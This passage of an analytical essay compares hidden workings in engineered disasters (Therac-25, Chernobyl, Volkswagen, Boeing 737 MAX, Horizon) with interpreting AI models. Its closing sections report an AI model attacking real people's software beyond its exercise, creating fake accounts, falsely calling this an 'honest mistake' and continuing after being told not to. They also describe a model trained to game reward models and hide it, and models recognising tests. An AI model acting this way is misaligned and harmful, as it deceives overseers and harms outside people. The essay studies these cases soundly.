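American reactors have not had another meltdown since 1979, when the industry began to reform its training and share more information about faults. They have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, so by the 3/*n* rule the upper bound on their meltdown rate is one per 1,500 reactor-years. This record is encouraging, but it is compatible with most of the range of meltdown rates that Downer cites for reactors worldwide.

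### The Boeing 737 MAX

The operators at Three Mile Island misread a system whose design was available to them, but the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had to control a system that Boeing had not told them existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives a detailed history.

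The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one, so it could not distinguish a dangerously steep angle from a broken sensor. If it had compared both, it could at least have detected that they disagreed and stopped.

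Some people at Boeing knew about the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Hours later it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The project's chief engineer, who had approved the change, later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. MCAS was opaque mostly because of secrecy, but partly because of poor communication inside the company.

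On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed the stabiliser moving when it should not. He told the crew to use two switches that cut the stabiliser's electrical power, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day the same plane took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

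On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that a faulty sensor could make the stabiliser push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the movement could start again five seconds after pilots countered it. The bulletin told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included the two switches. The FAA issued similar instructions on 7 November. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft because officials thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. On 10 November, after many requests from airlines, Boeing told them how MCAS worked, and the press reported it within two days.

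On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew did use the switches. But the plane was flying very fast, and they could not move the stabiliser with the hand-operated wheel. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

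Telling pilots about MCAS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent a crash. The crew on 28 October survived without knowing it existed, because someone recognised the symptom and knew how to stop it. A note about the switches would probably have helped the next crew more than a description of the software. By the following March, airlines had both the procedure and the description, but Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the FAA's instructions were still inadequate. They did not explain how MCAS used its sensors or require training on it, and the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The false reading also set off several other warnings at once, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

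Disclosure would have been more useful years earlier, to people who had time to change the design. If FAA engineers had known about the single sensor, the increased power and the simulator test, they could have demanded a safer system before the plane carried passengers. They would still have had to act on what they knew. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The version of MCAS that regulators eventually approved compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back. These changes protect passengers even if a pilot has forgotten what MCAS does.

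### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch errors

The FAA's fear that more information would confuse pilots was plausible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting what the model would produce, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

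That study used one kind of task and one kind of explanation. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Whether the system explained its answers made no detectable difference.

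Newer work has not found a general benefit either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations that described causes helped people notice when the AI was wrong, and other studies in which complicated explanations misled them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), it remains unclear whether explanations improve decisions or mainly affect how confident people feel.

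These studies do not show that understanding is useless for finding faults. Most of them test people who have a few minutes to judge each answer, while an engineer may have months to examine a system and can change it afterwards. Many of the explanations are also only text supporting an answer and may not describe how the model reached it. The apartment experiments are stronger evidence because people saw the actual formula.

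Explanations seem to help more when people can check them against something else. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people judged claims with help from an AI system. They reported using its explanations less often when it was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%), although a safety check is needed most when the system is wrong. But some participants found errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence it was supposed to summarise, which they could do without knowing anything about the model's internal computations.

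## Cases in which hidden workings delayed the discovery of harm

Outside evidence can expose a system's errors only if somebody has that evidence and a reason to look at it. Danger or harm continued for months or years in cases involving a radiotherapy machine, a nuclear reactor, a range of diesel cars and an accounting system, because the people who could have stopped it did not know what was wrong. Investigators later recorded who knew what, so we can ask how much of each delay came from hidden workings.

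### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files, but they could get little information about how AECL had developed the software.

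To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. The beam hit a target, and a filter weakened and evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in its path, it could burn through the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. The company's 1983 safety analysis ignored programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

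The software had at least two dangerous faults, one of which only a fast typist would trigger. After an operator typed in a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator changed "X-ray" to "electron" and finished editing within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at X-ray strength.

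The other fault involved a counter: the program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass through a setup routine, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button at that moment. The patient should have received 86 rads (a unit of radiation dose) but may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

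AECL did not know about these faults when it sold the machine. One programmer had written the software over several years and left little documentation. After patients were injured, AECL knew about the injuries but its customers did not. In June 1985 a hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

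Staff at Yakima later said that this figure was one reason they did not suspect the machine when a patient developed striped burns in December 1985. AECL wrote to them that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. After a patient was burned at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, AECL told the hospital's physicist that it knew of no overdoses, according to the physicist. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

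The physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much practice, they could reproduce the error by editing the prescription quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast. Hager found how to trigger the error without the source code, which AECL later refused to give to users. Earlier use had been poor evidence of safety. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, but by the 3/*n* rule this showed only that fewer than about one patient in 170 would have an accident.

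A simple device could have prevented at least one of the overdoses. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton hospital recommended a sensor that would check the turntable independently of the computer, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install one. A sensor linked to a switch that kept the beam off would have protected the Yakima patient in 1987. It would not have been enough at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator wanted but the beam was too strong. AECL eventually added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and, like the sensor, could work without anyone knowing why the software had failed.

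### The Chernobyl reactor

The designers of the Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 had known about a flaw in its shutdown system for more than two years. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest account and reprints the findings of a Soviet commission.

Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

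This did little harm if many rods were already partly lowered, but on the night of the accident the operators had raised nearly all of them. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The Soviet commission reported that with the equivalent of only seven, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. Steam bubbles in the cooling water also sped up the reaction, and this effect grew stronger as operators withdrew more rods.

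Engineers measured the flaw in late 1983, while starting up a reactor in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. They proposed a better control rod and a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the flaw and promised changes, but nobody made them, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

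The plants heard about the flaw, but their staff did not learn how dangerous it could be, so it is only partly true that the designers hid it from the operators. The Soviet commission thought that the designers themselves had not worked out the possible consequences, and found that nobody had calculated how the reactor would behave below half power. The operators thought the 15-rod minimum was meant to keep the power evenly distributed. They also had no convenient way to see how close they were to the minimum, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

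Secrecy played a clearer part before and after these events. In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that some experts regard as a forerunner of Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, while a commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The managers of other plants did not learn the real causes. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl operators had broken the rules, and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. When foreign analysts tried to reproduce the explosion from the published figures, some found that the known effects were too weak to explain it and looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to propose the effect of the rods publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

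Nobody knows for certain whether the rods triggered the explosion. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but a pump failure could also have set off a disaster in a reactor in that state. The advisers also criticised the operators, who ran a test at less than a third of the planned power and changed the procedure on the spot.

Less than six weeks after the accident, officials announced that rods would always stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core and that the minimum number of rods would rise from 15 to 30. Engineers later installed a shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds. Similar limits on the rods had been available in 1983. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that night, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that explaining the danger to staff was no substitute for a reactor that met its design standards. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident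 and had a strong reason to blame the design, but he was right about this, because a better rod, like the later changes to MCAS, works even if the operators forget a warning.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately hid how their diesel cars controlled emissions. According to the company's plea agreement with the US Justice Department, managers realised in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel car that both met the new American limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and attracted enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on rollers, using published speed patterns. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected these patterns and ran the emissions controls properly during tests. At other times it cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but in November 2006 a senior manager told them to continue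 and not to get caught.

In about 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen released the update in about 2014 and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement.

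The people who exposed the software did so by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, according to a presentation by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University laboratory that ran the tests. The ICCT chose cars sold in the United States because emission limits were stricter there. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the value of the contract at about $69,000.

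For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars around California with portable measuring equipment. On the regular test routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the state's laboratory. The third car generally met it on the road too, except on steep rural routes. The researchers did not name the makers, but WVU Today (2015) identified the first two cars as Volkswagens.

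The tests revealed excess emissions but did not identify the cause. Thompson and colleagues noted that the dirtiest car emitted up to 90% more while burning soot out of its filter, but that increase was far too small to explain emissions 15 times the limit. They warned that their results applied only to the three cars they had tested.

American regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company gave them false explanations and offered repairs that it knew did not address the cause. It admitted the truth on 3 September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that about 590,000 affected cars were sold in the United States.

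American law already required carmakers to describe and justify any device that reduced the effectiveness of emissions controls. Volkswagen left its device out of its applications for approval. Road tests before approval would have revealed the excess pollution without relying on the company's honesty. The European Union began requiring such tests in 2017.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Outside measurement was much harder for users of Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The supplier was ICL, which became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Between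 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon.

Faults in Horizon made some branches appear to be missing money that had never existed. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could record a transfer of cash within a branch twice, so that the accounts showed more cash than the branch held. In 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem had been around for years. In 2010 staff of the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed another fault, which had affected about 60 branches. A note of the meeting recorded a concern that telling branches might affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of theft, and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

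Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this for years and acknowledged it only after subpostmasters had sued. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu's records of known errors were important evidence, and the Post Office had resisted disclosing them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

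Fujitsu's engineers could trace and explain many of these faults, so the faults were secret rather than inherently opaque. An expertise gap made things worse, because few subpostmasters or jurors could judge technical evidence about software. Many subpostmasters also recalled a helpline telling them that nobody else was having such problems. The truth may have taken 20 years to establish mainly because subpostmasters had nothing to compare Horizon's figures with. Hager could measure the radiation and the West Virginia team could measure the exhaust. Subpostmasters could count the cash in the till, but only Horizon recorded how much should have been there.

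#### The presumption that computers work

The law made it harder still for subpostmasters to challenge those figures. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 law had required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served little purpose. Defendants then had to raise real doubt about Horizon to obtain its error records, which they often needed in order to raise that doubt.

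A court can reach the wrong verdict this way even if the system is nearly always right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and that faults create a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals a large sum each year, theft causes another 12. More than half of the subpostmasters facing a large shortfall would then be innocent, although Horizon had been right 99.99% of the time. The same reasoning holds whenever the crime is also rare. A computer's general reliability is therefore weak evidence that a disputed record is correct, and the court needs to know how often the system produces errors of the kind in dispute.

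Restoring the old law might not have helped much, because Fujitsu's staff already gave courts statements vouching for Horizon. Requiring the Post Office to hand over the error records whenever it relied on the system would have been more useful. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records in criminal cases, while the presumption was still in force. A similar problem arises in product liability law when injured people have to prove a fault they cannot see.

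### Secrecy, ignorance and outside checks

The delays differ greatly in length, and so do the reasons for them.

| Case | Who knew of the fault | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Nobody until April 1986, though AECL knew of injuries | 10 months from the first overdose to the discovery of the first fault | A hospital physicist's experiments |
| Chernobyl | The designers, from 1983 | About two and a half years from discovery to the explosion | The accident, then foreign analysts' calculations |
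| Volkswagen | Managers and engineers, from 2006 | About seven years of sales | Road tests, then pressure from regulators |
| Horizon | Fujitsu's staff, and the Post Office in part | About 20 years from installation to the High Court ruling | Evidence disclosed in a lawsuit |

The longest delays came when a company knew the truth and had reason to conceal it. Boeing's silence about MCAS on the 737 MAX was a similar failure. Ignorance played a larger part with the Therac-25 and at Chernobyl, but secrecy prolonged it. The missing information was often about earlier failures, and a doctor or plant manager could have used it without training in software or reactor physics. If the Tyler hospital had known in March 1986 about the injuries in Georgia, Ontario and Washington, it would have had good reason to keep its Therac-25 out of use.

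All four systems were also designed by hand, which made their faults easier to explain once someone with access looked. AECL found the fault in the Therac-25's counter within a couple of weeks of the last overdose, even though it checked the hardware first. Engineers with full access to a large neural network might find no single line that caused a failure. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about how long inherent opacity would delay an investigation.

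The outside checks, however, did not depend on readable code. The circuit that cuts off an excessive beam is a simple guard of the kind Rushby describes, and it would work just as well if a neural network controlled the beam. A sensor in an exhaust pipe would also work if a neural network controlled the engine, although a check made after a product goes on sale would come too late for a reactor.

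### Cases chosen because they ended badly

People study these systems because they caused scandals or disasters, so these cases cannot show how often opacity leads to harm. Suppose that four out of 1,000 opaque systems end in disaster. If four out of 1,000 transparent systems do too, opacity has made no difference to the risk, yet the four opaque cases would be just as alarming. To learn whether opacity raises the risk, a researcher would have to count the harmful and harmless systems of both kinds. CFCs also damaged the ozone layer for decades even though their chemical structure was known, so a long delay in discovering harm does not by itself show that a technology's workings were hidden.

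Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators search the files of failed systems for ignored warnings, but few people search the files of systems that never failed, which may contain just as many. The design flaw at Chernobyl looks like an obvious warning now, but at the time many people in the Soviet nuclear industry believed the conditions that made it dangerous would never arise.

Leveson and Turner describe a hidden editing fault that the Therac-20 shared with the Therac-25. The fault killed patients on the Therac-25 but injured nobody on the Therac-20, whose protective circuits, or interlocks, stopped the beam each time. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found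 that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the fault. This comparison is better evidence about interlocks than more accidents would be, but it does not show how much difference it would have made if users could have read the code.

Selecting famous cases can also make opacity look less harmful than it is, because harm that stays hidden is left out. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by US government auditors that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. Hospitals had no legal duty to report them until 1990. If Hager had been less persistent, the Tyler patients' injuries might have remained unexplained, as the first Yakima patient's did for a year.

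The best way to find out how common such harm is would be to test many systems without waiting for a scandal. The ICCT did this for European diesel cars built before road tests began in 2017, by reviewing about 1,400 government laboratory tests. Emissions of nitrogen oxides were suspiciously high in 85% of the tests on cars built to the older of two standards and in 77% of the tests on cars built to the newer one. Many companies besides Volkswagen therefore probably sold cars that were much dirtier than they appeared. However, the ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading does not prove cheating. Carmakers were also unusually tempted to cheat, because they knew exactly what the official test would be and could save money by passing it dishonestly. The figures cannot be applied to hospitals or power stations, where nobody has done a comparable survey.

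## Whether inspecting AI models reveals dangerous behaviour

Volkswagen's engineers hid their cheating in lines of code, which an investigator with the right file could in principle have read. A neural network's behaviour isn't written out in this way, so interpretability researchers have to search the numbers inside the model for signs of dangerous behaviour.

### The case for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei traces many AI risks to opacity. Training may give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and developers who cannot see how the model works struggle to rule this out. Asking the model is unreliable, like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also makes it hard to prove that such dangers exist, which he thinks may be why people disagree so sharply about them. Developers add filters to stop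 models from giving out dangerous information, but they can find the prompts that get around a filter only by trying them.

Amodei wants a check-up for AI models, like a brain scan, that would probably reveal a wide range of problems before a model goes on sale. He bet that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He feared this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

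He also calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but the history of medicines makes this doubtful. Even his narrower point, that developers grow AI models more than they build them, has precedents, since farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. But inspection is worth having if it can find dangerous tendencies that tests miss, even if the ignorance isn't new.

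### How researchers read a model's activity

As a model processes its input, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers hoped that each number would represent one concept, and in early work on image models some did. One neuron (a single position in the list) responded to cars, drawing on neurons that responded to wheels for the lower part of the picture. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. The reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons.

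A made-up network with two neurons can represent three concepts this way:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Doubt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a concept's row and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present, with negative totals counted as zero. A text about bridges produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for bridges and zero for the other two concepts. A text about bridges and music produces (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each of them and zero for doubt. But if all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

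In a real model nobody knows the patterns in advance. To find them, researchers record the activations for a large amount of text and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations *x* from a stock of patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. It gives each pattern a strength *f*ᵢ, which cannot be negative, and adds them up:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

In its simplest form, training adjusts the patterns and strengths to make this quantity small:

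‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second penalises using many patterns at once, and the researchers choose λ to set the size of the penalty. The resulting patterns are called features, and many of them match ideas that people recognise. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for musical genres that express discontent.

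Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, often using another AI model to read them. They can check the label by changing the feature's strength and watching the output. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than the texts alone, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

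Researchers can also trace how features activate other features, in chains called circuits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin.

With a simpler tool, the probe, a researcher looks for one thing chosen beforehand. The researcher collects the model's activations from, say, honest and dishonest statements, and fits a weighted sum of them to separate the two groups. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" but work.

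### Why an explanation can be incomplete or wrong

Features explain only part of what a model does. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them. The autoencoder also never reconstructs the activations exactly, and a dangerous tendency could lie in the part it misses. It is especially likely to miss rare concepts, because leaving out a pattern that matters in one text in a million hardly changes its average error.

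Labels can also mislead. A feature that responds most strongly to bridges might respond weakly to something else, and a researcher who reads only the strongest examples would miss this. One commenter on Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* warned that features may not quite mean what researchers think. Another wrote that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

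These gaps matter most when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that an inspection would find it 90% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the tendency is there falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the inspection would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5.3%. If nobody knows how often the inspection works, a clean result does not support any particular figure. Nanda notes that an inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and that it is unclear whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%.

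### What inspection can add to testing

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) gives up his earlier view that interpretability was the realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe. He still considers the research worth funding as one layer of defence among several. He accepts that a deceptive model could behave well whenever people were watching, but objects that people who reject black-box testing for this reason do not hold interpretability to the same standard. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither method to achieve this for AI far more intelligent than people.

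Two imperfect methods can be much better than one. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and inspection independently misses 20%, the two together miss only 4%. For the two together to miss no more than one in a thousand, each could miss only about 3%. But if the same models get past both methods, using both still misses 20%. Engineers met the same problem when separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The argument for inspection is therefore strongest if it catches the dangerous models that behavioural tests miss, as Nanda hopes it will when he describes interpretability as a source of "de-correlated signal".

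Nanda's research has moved in the same direction. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now preferred methods it could check on current models. He cited work at Anthropic in which adding a pattern to a model's activations did better than more complicated techniques.

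Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the whole attempt to explain AI models part by part. They argue that years of effort have given no insight into AI behaviour because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. They note that Google DeepMind's researchers had announced two months earlier that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders.

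The objection has some merit, because even a complete list of a model's features might leave its behaviour as hard to predict as the weather. But "no insight" is too strong. The Dallas circuit explains how a model answers one kind of question, though not whether it will deceive someone. The objection is also weaker against probes. A probe for dishonesty could be useful even if nobody could explain the rest of the model, as long as someone has measured how often the probe is right.

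### Searching for planted faults

One way to measure how often inspection works is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic did this. One group trained a model to exploit flaws it had learned about in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model added unnecessary chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models wrongly favour such recipes. The group also trained the model to conceal this behaviour. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

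Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The result supports giving investigators more access, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also read the training data. Only one of the four teams lacked the extra access. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was that team.

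Some methods that used only inputs and outputs also worked well in the same study. In one, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. A commenter on Nanda's post suspected that this would work less well on commercial models, because companies put much more effort into polishing what those models say. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the people who planted it know that it exists and can describe it.

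Companies now inspect models before release, but their published results do not always show what the inspection added. For its Mythos 5.2 model, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a particular choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, which could have become more or less careful. Anthropic could test this by suppressing the recognition inside the model, running the same tests again and comparing the results.

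A clean inspection is also only part of the argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies contrary to their developers' intentions. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, the training that these models received, and an assessment of the models themselves. It describes each ground as making hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion follows only if the grounds are at least partly independent. If a model's ability to recognise tests undermined several of them, the four together might be little stronger as evidence than the best one alone.

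### Explaining the July 2026 incident

When a model causes trouble, investigators have a specific event to explain. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

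In the worst run, the model first tried the permitted routes and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, and the model, while trying to add it again, replied that it had made an "honest mistake". The maintainer never accepted the code. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI found no real-world harm.

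This case is a better test of inherent opacity than Volkswagen or Horizon, because secrecy did little to slow the investigation. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts with each other, including Mythos 5's reasoning text. In it, the model called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. An obvious explanation is that the model attacked because of this mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model would have had just before it submitted the code, replacing misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue from each version 25 times, with simulated responses in place of the internet,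 and separately asked it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

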